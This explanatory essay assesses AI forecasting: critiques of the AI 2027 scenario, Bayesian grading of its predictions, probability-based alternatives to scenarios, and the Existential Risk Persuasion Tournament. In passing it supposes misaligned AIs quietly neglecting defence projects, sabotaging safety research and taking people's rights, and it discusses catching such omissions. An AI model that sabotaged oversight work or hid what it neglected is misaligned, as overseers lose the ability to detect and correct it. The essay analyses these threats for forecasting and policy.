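A graph on the *AI 2027* website showed a curve that did not come from the model. Kokotajlo and Alexander had welcomed new METR results that matched the curve before titotal pointed this out, and the team later found that the curve also contained a mistake. AI Futures Project replied that the model's own central path was lower in 2025, so the new results would have looked even better against that path. The choice of curve greatly affects the grading. In February 2026, the same METR measurements were at 1.04 times the pace of the model's central path, but only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve.

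The AI Futures Project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each, corrected the graph, and added a warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". It has since built a new model. By August 2026 the project gave the most weight to how much AI speeds up coding, partly because people disagree strongly about the shape of the time-horizon curve. Kokotajlo was struck that projections from coding speedup, time horizons and company revenue all gave similar dates. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the team acknowledged that its members might have been biased towards their existing views.

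A single wrong input can make a model of this kind badly wrong. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Alexander on two earlier forecasters, Cotra and Davidson. He says they were close on spending and the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true figure was 200%. Over five years, algorithms would become about 4 times better at the assumed rate and 243 times better at the true one.

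The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. Plans based on such a date should allow for further revisions.

titotal's critique damages the story less than it damages the models. Lifland told AXRP that the timeline forecast was done fairly late and mainly explained the team's reasoning, so the plot did not come out of the code. This means that a bug in the code cannot refute the plot, but it also means that the models gave the story's date less support than a reader might have assumed.

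### What early accuracy says about the later catastrophe

When Collier asked how far his record should lead her to trust *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo said, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." Bayes' rule, the formula for changing a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a more exact answer. Suppose a reader gives the scenario's trajectory a 10% chance. One of its early details then comes true. The reader thinks this detail had an 80% chance of happening if the trajectory is real and a 50% chance if it is not. The new probability is

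(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.53,

or about 15%. The detail was quite likely to come true anyway, so its success is only modest evidence. The next table shows how the result changes with other kinds of evidence, starting from 10% each time.

| Evidence | Chance if the trajectory is real | Chance if it is not | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detail above comes true | 80% | 50% | 15% |
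| A detail that most forecasts share comes true | 95% | 90% | 10.5% |
| A detail that few others expected comes true | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| The detail in the first row fails | 20% | 50% | 4% |

*AI 2027* correctly predicted better coding agents and bigger data centres, but this hardly distinguishes it from rival forecasts. In April 2025 most people who followed AI expected the same, including many who thought a catastrophe very unlikely. Chinese nationalisation of AI research by mid-2026 would have been much stronger evidence for the scenario, because few other forecasts included it. It didn't happen, but that counts against the scenario's later events only to the extent that they depend on it. Max Harms thought those events could happen even if China didn't steal the model weights.

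Several correct details can also be weaker evidence than their number suggests. Five details like the one in the first row would raise the probability from 10% to 54% if they were independent. If all five came true because AI became good at programming, they provide little more evidence than one alone.

The early chapters are especially weak evidence about the catastrophe, because everything that happens before the committee votes is equally likely on the way to the race ending or the slowdown ending. If a reader raises the probability of the trajectory from 10% to 15%, and still thinks that 40% of such futures end in catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe by that route rises from 4% to 6%.

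Other evidence could change it, such as evidence about whether training reliably removes unwanted goals from advanced systems, and whether companies stop when they see clear warnings. Events like the Hugging Face attack are more relevant here than a correct forecast of OpenAI's revenue.

Kokotajlo's earlier success is some evidence that he is good at this kind of forecasting, and a reason to take his later chapters more seriously. But his best predictions in 2021 were about the next steps in an existing technology, and his worst were about how society would respond. The catastrophe depends on both the technology and society's response, and also on the goals of systems that nobody has built. He told Collier that *AI 2027* should be harder to get right in one respect, because it required foreseeing more technological transitions than the earlier story did.

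### The scenarios nobody remembers

A successful forecast is also weaker evidence when people notice only the forecasts that succeed. If 100 people each write a scenario with five independent predictions, and each prediction has a 50% chance of coming true, about three of them will get all five right by luck. Few people will reread the other 97 scenarios, so those three writers will look like experts.

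Collections of AI predictions show that failures are common. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast that an AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, by the end of the year. The best score at that point was about 37%. The collection also marks as false a claim that within six months a small model would match GPT-4 and be able to take in effectively unlimited text. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay about AGI by 2027 has a mixed record. A scorecard with the same title as the essay, *Situational Awareness* (2026), rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track and one as clearly wrong, and leaves four undecided. The scorecard's writer disclosed that AI probably generated more than 30% of its text.

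People also cite a scenario's successful predictions and leave out its failures. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026, but doesn't mention there that the predictions in the next chapter, about China, had failed. As a co-author, he has an interest in the scenario's reputation, but readers with no such interest also repeat only the striking successes.

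This problem is worse for *What 2026 looks like* than for *AI 2027*. The earlier scenario became widely known largely because it had done well, whereas *AI 2027* was famous within weeks, before anyone could know how accurate it was. Even so, *AI 2027* gets quarterly updates and press reviews that other scenarios from 2025 do not. It would be fairer to pick a set of scenarios on the day they appear, including some in which AI progress stalls, and grade them all by the same rules.

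## Why do some forecasters think scenarios are poor evidence for planning?

Forecasters who compete on accuracy mostly object to planners using scenarios alone. A scenario describes something that could happen, but it usually has no probability, and nobody can score it fairly afterwards. The best-known of these critics would keep the scenarios and add probabilities.

Philip Tetlock's research helped identify superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments. He is also chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that surveys experts and skilled forecasters (*About FRI*). Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) proposed combining plausible futures with judgements of how likely each one is in *A Better Crystal Ball*, first published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020. Good Judgment endorses the proposal in its own piece of the same title, though the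 company sells forecasts of this kind.

In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Molly Hickman of the forecasting website Metaculus and the RAND researchers Agachi and Jørgensen argue that scenario planning doesn't show which futures are more likely, while forecasting questions are so narrow that their answers are of little use alone. Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, hosts *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list of questions for forecasters that comes with a warning that the future of AI may be particularly hard to forecast.

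These arguments concern scenarios or forecasting in general, and most predate *AI 2027*, so they don't show what forecasters as a group think of that story. Forecasters also disagree among themselves. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, is a competitive forecaster. Several of the most direct attacks on the story come from people with other backgrounds, including Taylor Lunt, a programmer; Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum; and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry's claims.

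### Stories without probabilities

*AI 2027* has two endings and gives no probability for either. Suppose a government can afford inspectors for an AI treaty or a stockpile of protective equipment, but not both. The inspectors are useful mainly if the leading countries slow AI development, and the equipment mainly if they race. Without probabilities, the endings show why each might be needed but don't help the government choose.

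The newsletter *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* reports a similar complaint from Marcus, along with his estimate of the scenario's probability. He gave each of eight conditions for the scenario a 5% chance and multiplied them to get about one in 26 billion. This calculation treats the conditions as independent and counts only the futures that meet all eight, so it can't show that a broader AI takeover is unlikely.

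The *AI 2027* team partly addressed the complaint by publishing probabilities for the arrival of various AI abilities. But a planner also needs to know how likely governments are to slow down and how likely an AI is to turn against its makers.

Stories are also hard to score. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a writer thinks a detail has a 20% chance and includes it because the story needs something at that point. As a 20% forecast, its expected score is

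0.2 × (0.2 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.2 − 0)² = 0.16.

If a grader treats the detail as a claim that the event is certain, the expected score is 0.8. The writer's beliefs are the same in both cases, but a reader can't tell from the story what they are.

Graders can check a scenario's individual predictions, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did, but they have to choose afterwards which ones to count. Forecasting tournaments set the questions in advance, so the Forecasting Research Institute could compare the accuracy of the 169 people it brought together in 2022. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. But nobody can yet score the participants' forecasts for 2100, so long-range probabilities have some of the same weakness as scenarios.

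### Guesses that look like research

In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt objected that the research behind *AI 2027* made guesses look like findings. titotal found errors in the team's timeline model, but Lunt's objection would apply even if the code were perfect.

Lunt examined one step in the team's forecast of AI progress. The step starts with a superhuman coder, an AI that can outdo human programmers, and ends with an AI that can do the best human researcher's job faster and more cheaply. The forecast lists four possibilities for how long this step would take people working without the superhuman coder.

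| Possibility | Chance | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| The coder can already do it, or nearly | 15% | 0 |
| Training the missing skills takes no more computing power | 25% | 2 |
| Training them takes more computing power | 30% | 5 |
| The step requires new science | 30% | 5 |

The average is 3.5 years. The forecast then shortens the step to about 0.3 years because AI would speed up the research, fivefold at the start and 25-fold by the end. Lunt accepted this reasoning but asked where the inputs came from. The team had justified one of the five-year figures by looking at the past decade of AI progress and guessing that such an obstacle would take years, but not decades, to overcome. If both five-year figures were 50 years instead, the average would be 30.5 years. Lunt suspected that the four probabilities were all fairly close to 25% because the team had little reason to think one possibility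 more likely than another.

Lifland replied that the forecasts "clearly involved a ton of guesswork" but were still among the best available, and that people had to base their expectations on something. He objected to Lunt calling the team's intuitions arbitrary, saying the team had thought about the subject for longer than almost anyone, had used some surveys, and had a record of earlier predictions. He agreed that the research pages should have had a stronger warning, and suggested one.

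Lunt doubted that a warning would help, because few readers would reach the research pages, and the citations, statistics and detailed story would still make the team seem more confident than it was. Lifland answered that stories are very unusual in academic work, and that the project might have looked more academic without one. Lunt agreed that the story looked less academic than the research. Readers may therefore give the forecast too much credit because they find the story vivid. Removing the story would solve that problem, but readers may also give the forecast too much credit because they assume that the 193 pages of supporting material contain more evidence than they do.

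Lunt was unsure whether the project had been worthwhile. It drew attention to a problem that Lunt also took seriously, but Lunt worried that if no disaster has happened by 2028, the public might dismiss AI safety as it dismissed the predicted apocalypse of 2012. Lifland thought this concern was reasonable. He said the team had not expected so many readers, and that it should have made its uncertainty about dates clearer or set the story later.

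Adding probabilities would not have satisfied Lunt, who did not think a number was necessarily better than "I don't know". When Kokotajlo asked for a date for superhuman coders, Lunt gave 2050 but called the estimate essentially worthless. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too poorly founded to guide policy. Tetlock and other forecasters think explicit probabilities are still worth having, because people can compare and combine them, and eventually score some of them.

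Lunt's post also illustrates the main defence of concrete scenarios. It opens with Scott Alexander's remark that the *AI 2027* team wanted to be specific enough for people to disagree and write their own version. Lunt did so, with a list of predictions for the end of 2027. For example, *AI 2027* predicts that by July 2027 a studio will be able to make a game of 2025 quality in a month, and Lunt predicts that none will. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* argues more generally that people find it much easier to correct a flawed model than to build their own.

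### Buterin's changed premise

A reader who accepts most of *AI 2027* can still reach different policies by changing one assumption. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) expected slower progress than the scenario depicts, but accepted its technology for the sake of argument. It seemed inconsistent to him that the leading AI becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same. He argued that a world that can cure cancer and ageing by 2029, as the scenario suggests, should also be much better at stopping a bioweapon.

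Buterin estimated that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Without immunity in the population, a person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold cut would bring that down to one or fewer, so outbreaks would generally die out. Rapid genetic sequencing could also detect an unfamiliar virus before it reached everyone. Buterin thought if the strongest AI could cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second strongest could install filters and sensors in buildings.

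These defences would work only if the leading AI did not control all local security forces, could not hack every defence at once, and could not persuade people that defending themselves was unnecessary. Buterin thought all three conditions were achievable. Software developers could use equally good AI to find flaws before releasing their code, and people could use their own AI to check what others told them. He still thought a war with AI would be extremely dangerous. But an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

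Some policies make sense whether or not defences keep up with the leading AI, but others do not.

| Policy | If one AI can easily defeat everyone | If defences can keep up |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down superintelligence | Helps | Helps, and gives time to build defences |
| Fund alignment research | Helps | Helps |
| Require AI companies to be more open | Helps | Helps |
| Restrict open-weight models | May keep dangerous abilities from attackers | May leave defenders too far behind |
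| Help a well-meaning company win the race | May be the only safe route | May remove every check on that company's AI |

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed with Buterin that hostility to open models could be risky, and he did not want a single dominant AI to be the only plan either. Buterin's argument is therefore less a rebuttal of Kokotajlo than a warning to readers who conclude from the scenario that a trustworthy country or company must win.

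Kokotajlo disagreed that the defences would exist. In the race ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal, so people have no loyal AI assistants to protect them. The AIs best able to design defences are misaligned, and could quietly neglect the projects that would stop them. He thought defenders with a trustworthy AI would probably lose if they were six months behind. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expected making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than that. He accepted that a real attack would probably be messier than the one in the story.

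Tom Davidson, another AI forecaster, thought a six-month gap might matter less because physical infrastructure takes years to build. He also suggested that developers could catch an AI neglecting useful defences by asking it for the 50 most promising projects, then checking whether a list from human experts included good ideas the AI had left out. Kokotajlo doubted that employees would agree on what an omission meant, since a company can also neglect useful safety work without anyone concluding that it is evil.

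This disagreement is largely about whether a capable and trustworthy AI will exist outside the leading project, and how far behind it will be. People can look for evidence about both, for example by measuring the gaps between companies. Buterin could identify the assumption because the story described what the attackers and defenders had, a detail that a statement like "AI has a 20% chance of taking power by 2030" would not have included.

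Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own scenario in three to five pages, covering the preparations, where events diverge from *AI 2027*, and what happens until about 2035. He predicted that Buterin would run into problems, such as explaining who would build the protective AI before the leading company's systems could interfere. Even a convincing scenario would not show how likely Buterin's plan was to work.

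### What would a policy change?

Comparing the two endings of *AI 2027* can make slowing down look more effective than it would be. In the ending without a catastrophe, *AI 2027* also assumes that the slowdown produces a controllable AI and that the people in charge use it fairly well. Suppose catastrophe follows in 50 of every 100 futures in which the committee slows down, and in 70 of every 100 in which it races. Slowing down would then reduce the risk by 20 percentage points, although the two endings make the reduction look like 100.

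The Forecasting Research Institute produces conditional forecasts of the effects of policies. These can also mislead, because governments often act when they already have reason to worry. If a government is more likely to adopt a policy after alarming evidence about AI appears, a forecast of high risk under that policy may partly reflect the evidence rather than the policy's effect.

| | Chance that governments slow down | Catastrophe if they slow down | Catastrophe if they race |
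|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming evidence | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| No alarming evidence | 10% | 5% | 10% |

Slowing down reduces the risk in both rows. But catastrophe happens in 36% of all futures in which governments slow down, and in only 19% of those in which they race, because most slowdowns happen in the dangerous futures. A forecaster could report these figures correctly and still give the impression that slowing down causes catastrophes.

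The endings of *AI 2027* avoid this problem because they share the same history up to the vote, but they give only one continuation of each choice. A forecaster could have several teams write or act out many continuations from the same starting point, then ask other forecasters how likely each kind of outcome was after each choice. This would combine the story's account of causes with probabilities a planner could use.

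### Questions drawn from scenarios

Scoblic and Tetlock propose addressing these problems by turning scenarios into clusters of questions. Planners first write several different futures, then look for early events that would be more likely in one future than in the others. They turn each event into a question with a deadline and a clear test, and ask skilled forecasters for probabilities. A cluster is more useful than a single question because any one event can happen for unrelated reasons.

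Agachi and colleagues describe a process in which planners choose a topic, write scenarios, and then identify what drives each scenario and what people would observe if that driver were growing stronger. In *AI 2027*, for example, one driver is AI taking over AI research. A possible sign is that AI companies hire fewer researchers while their models improve faster. Planners might then ask forecasters whether a named company will employ fewer researchers at the end of 2027 than at the start, and add a second question about its models' progress. As the forecasts change and the answers become known, planners revise the scenarios and brief decision-makers.

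A planner using this method no longer has to accept or reject a scenario as a whole. If signs of automated research appear but signs of government involvement don't, the planner can keep the first part of the story and rewrite the second. But the questions are still only as good as the scenarios they come from, and they won't cover a future that nobody has imagined.

### Conditional trees

Forecasters could ask thousands of questions about AI, so they need a way to find the few that matter most. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested one such method for the Forecasting Research Institute in *Conditional Trees*. They first asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk, and three highly skilled forecasters, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the world's population falling below 5,000 with AI as a direct cause. They then asked which earlier events would change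 that estimate substantially, leaving out events that participants gave less than a 10% chance at that point in the tree.

The interviews produced 75 questions about possible events. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much their forecast of the risk of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which depends on both how likely an answer is and how much it would change the forecast.

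A simple version of this measure is the average squared change in the forecast. If U is the final outcome and C is the earlier event, then

value = P(C) × [P(U | C) − P(U)]² + P(not C) × [P(U | not C) − P(U)]².

Knowing the answer should improve the forecaster's expected Brier score for U by this same amount. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI catastrophe by 2050 a 10% chance and can ask about three events before 2030. The last column compares each question's value with 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, the value of a question whose answer would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

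| Event before 2030 | Chance | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it doesn't | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a million deaths | 1% | 60% | 9.5% | 2.8% |
| A company catches its AI sabotaging safety research | 25% | 25% | 5% | 8.3% |
| AI companies' revenue doubles | 80% | 10.5% | 8% | 0.1% |

The question about sabotage is the most informative. A million deaths would change the forecast far more, but they are so unlikely that the forecaster can expect to learn little by asking about them. Revenue will probably double, and the forecaster would hardly change their mind whether or not it did.

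The forecaster can then choose another question for each branch, which turns the list into a tree. Suppose a company catches its AI sabotaging research, and governments have a 40% chance of agreeing to pause development. If catastrophe has a 10% chance with a pause and a 35% chance without one, the average risk is still 25%, and the pause question has 8% of the maximum value for that branch. If there is no sabotage, a pause might have a 10% chance and lower the risk only from 5.1% to 4.1%. The same question would have about 0.02% of the maximum value, so the forecaster should ask about something else.

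McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the interview questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular questions. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average. The highest-scoring question, at 6.3% of the maximum, was about AI causing large-scale deaths with an ineffective response. The second, at 3.6%, was about AI systems taking away people's rights or property on a large scale, for example by preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The best of the popular questions scored 0.28%.

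The sample was very small, and answering even the best questions would resolve little of the uncertainty. Value of information also depends on the forecasters' beliefs. If they are wrong about what leads to extinction, they will give high scores to the wrong questions. An informative answer can also come too late. Planners would learn a great deal about AI risk from large-scale deaths, but an earlier sign would be more useful.

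The participants' views influenced which questions they valued. All the experts were highly concerned about extinction, while the superforecasters were relatively sceptical. Both groups found questions about concrete harm informative, but the experts put more weight on whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* similarly found that sceptics were rarely persuaded by theoretical arguments, but said they would change their views if AI demonstrated dangerous abilities in the real world. Sceptics may therefore find a scenario more useful as a source of things to watch for than as an argument.

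Metaculus has invited the public to forecast extinction by 2100 and four of the most informative earlier events. Some of those questions will have answers in 2030, when researchers can begin to check whether forecasters change their minds as much as they said they would.

### The "best matching" scenario

The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried to attach numbers to scenarios, but had difficulty doing so. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and completes years of research in days or weeks. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems.

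The Forecasting Research Institute's survey asked experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as "best matching" the progress made. The Institute originally reported the answers as probabilities, saying that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, pointed out that a scenario can be the closest of three without being accurate. Somebody who expected AI to stall completely would still have to choose slow progress, in which AI can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Bouchard also worried that calling such an ambitious future "slow" would push people's answers upwards.

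Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, agreed in November 2025 that it should have included the words "best matching" and promised to add them. He defended the choice of scenarios, saying that the question was not meant to cover the extremes and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

Bouchard then raised a further problem, which titotal worked through with numbers in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The expected share of a vote is different from the probability of an outcome, just as a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The share she expects is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. Readers wanted to know her 20%, but her best answer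 is 26% if the scoring rule rewards the smallest average squared error, and 10% if it rewards the smallest average absolute error.

By 2 December the Institute had changed the report. *Introducing LEAP*, its public announcement, now also says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. But we still can't tell from the new wording what the participants meant. titotal notes that one of them, the superforecaster David Mathers, admitted misreading the question, and others probably misread it too.

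The Institute had chosen the complicated wording so that it could score the answers, because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, said that asking experts about their colleagues helps separate a stubborn person's own opinion from what the panel is likely to say. He also said that the report's main findings rested on several kinds of evidence. Titotal agreed that the error affected only one of the report's 18 questions.

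titotal suggested asking experts directly how likely each scenario is, then asking how they expect the panel to vote. Nobody could score the direct answer objectively, but readers would know what it meant. The second answer could still be used to measure accuracy in 2030.

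## Can the probability of an unprecedented AI outcome be estimated well enough for policy?

Even a well-worded question about AI and human extinction may have no answer good enough to justify a law. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argued that governments should not rely on any of the estimates then in circulation. They did not object to researchers or companies making such forecasts, but they think governments should not restrict what people do on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If officials banned open-weight models, they would owe an explanation to everyone who benefits from them, and an expert's estimate of 10% would not be enough unless the expert could show how they arrived at it.

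### Past cases and tested theories

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from a reference class, a set of past cases such as other drivers in the same city. Choosing the class takes judgement, but in insurance a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Political events are harder to estimate this way. No country had left the euro by 2015, so forecasters had no exact precedent for a Greek exit. Tetlock suggested comparing it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

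People have tried to estimate the probability of unprecedented AI outcomes from the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that history offers qualitative lessons, but deny that any of these cases can be used to estimate how likely people are to build a superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

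A reliable theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has directly observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. The closest equivalent for AI is an estimate of how much computing power AGI would need, based on the assumption that it must match that of the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption much weaker than the ones about asteroids. Even if it were correct, it would not show whether people could control AGI.

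### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Without a reference class or a theory, forecasters have to use their own judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute made the most thorough attempt to collect such judgements in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Working in teams, they made forecasts, explained them to one another and revised them.

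The Institute offered money for persuasive arguments and for accurate short-term forecasts. A prize for correctly predicting human extinction could never be paid, so on distant questions the Institute rewarded participants for correctly predicting the other participants' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring.

A catastrophe meant an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes, and Narayanan and Kapoor quote the medians for AI.

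| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |

Estimates within each group varied even more. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by AI at 12% or higher, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or lower. A quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure so small that Narayanan and Kapoor could not tell it from zero on the published graph. They calculated that the estimates of a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly unworried superforecaster differed by a factor of at least 100.

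The wording of a question can matter even more. In a separate survey, the public's estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when researchers asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought wording probably affected the tournament less, because most of the experts had considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking about probabilities. This is plausible, but it was the employee's personal opinion, not a research finding.

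The tournament's designers hoped the two groups would learn from each other, but few people changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, especially on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

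Participants gave more practical reasons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more concerned about AI than most. He said the discussion was spread over 59 questions when it should have focused on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would move from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters thought recent progress in AI was hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Others complained that written comments were a poor way to argue about something so complicated, and that replies could take more than a week. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

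After considering the results, Scott Alexander lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction by AI from 33% to 20–25% and said he could not make himself go any lower. His new estimate is still more than 50 times the superforecasters' median.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the estimates mostly reflect what people already believed. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This may explain part of the gap between the two groups' estimates. But some people probably joined the movement because they already found the arguments about AI danger convincing, so the figures do not show which group was biased.

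### Could a track record show whom to trust?

A forecaster who can't justify a probability estimate might still earn trust by forecasting other events accurately. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic track record could show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks.

Their argument uses two scores. The Brier score is the squared error, so lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other, so higher is better. Someone who gives rain an 80% chance scores ln 0.8, or −0.22, if it rains, and ln 0.2, or −1.61, if it stays dry.

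Imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G's forecast for a one-in-a-million event is 10,000 times too high.

G makes mistakes only on events with a true probability below 1%, which are 1% of all the events. On these events, the average penalty is about 0.0025 under the logarithmic score and 0.000033 under the Brier score. Averaged over all the events, the gap between F and G is 100 times smaller, at about 0.000025 and 0.00000033 respectively.

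Luck easily hides gaps this small. A forecaster's score on one event typically varies by about 0.3, and the average over N events varies by about 0.3/√N. For this to be as small as the gap, N has to be about

(0.3 / 0.000025)² ≈ 140 million

under the logarithmic score and nearly a trillion under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor's own figures are about a hundred million and a trillion. No one will ever make that many forecasts, so in practice G's habit would go unnoticed.

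The numbers are this large partly because F and G answer different questions, so luck affects their scores separately. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would give F a 95% chance of being ahead under either score. Only about 1,000 of those would be about events with a true probability below 1%, and the rest could be left out. A tournament with 1,000 questions about such rare events could therefore show that G is the worse forecaster. Running one would take a lot of work but is possible.

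A test of forecasters on rare events would measure their skill only on the kinds of event it asked about. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe this prediction, because skill at predicting elections has little to do with predicting alien landings. Similarly, a forecaster who is good at judging the chance of a dam failure or a coup may be no better than anyone else at judging the chance of extinction by AI.

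The logarithmic score also has no upper limit on its penalty for underestimating a risk. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens scores minus infinity, which no later forecasts can offset. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages unsure forecasters to report the higher end of their range. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.0001%, 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The middle value is 0.01%, but the forecast with the best expected score is the average, about 2%.

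If there is a one-in-five chance that the risk is 10%, 2% is the right figure to use in a decision. But that figure depends almost entirely on the one-in-five estimate, which nobody can check.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The two groups were about equally accurate on the first 38 questions to have answers, but both badly underestimated progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities both groups had given to the actual outcomes.

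| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who trusted the tournament's risk estimates at all should trust the superforecasters more than the AI experts. These results suggest the opposite, at least for questions about what AI can do.

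The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected machines to remove several hundred thousand tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the actual figure was about 10,000. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend.

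Later panels have had mixed results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) reports that recent test scores suggest the median expert on its current panel is still substantially underestimating progress. Forecasts within the panel also vary widely. A quarter of its superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030 on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, far above the typical forecast.

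Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a separate survey with better results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. Forecasters can therefore predict AI progress quite well a year ahead, although their larger errors in this survey were again underestimates.

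### Does underestimating AI mean underestimating the danger?

A superforecaster who gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance in mathematics might also be wrong to give extinction by AI a 0.38% chance. But the extinction estimate depends on both how likely AGI is and how dangerous it would be, and AI's test scores are mainly evidence about how likely it is.

After the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that AGI would arrive by 2070. According to Astral Codex Ten, their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose to 1% under that assumption, still well below the AI experts' 3%. Most participants already thought AGI likely by 2100, but they disagreed more about what would happen afterwards.

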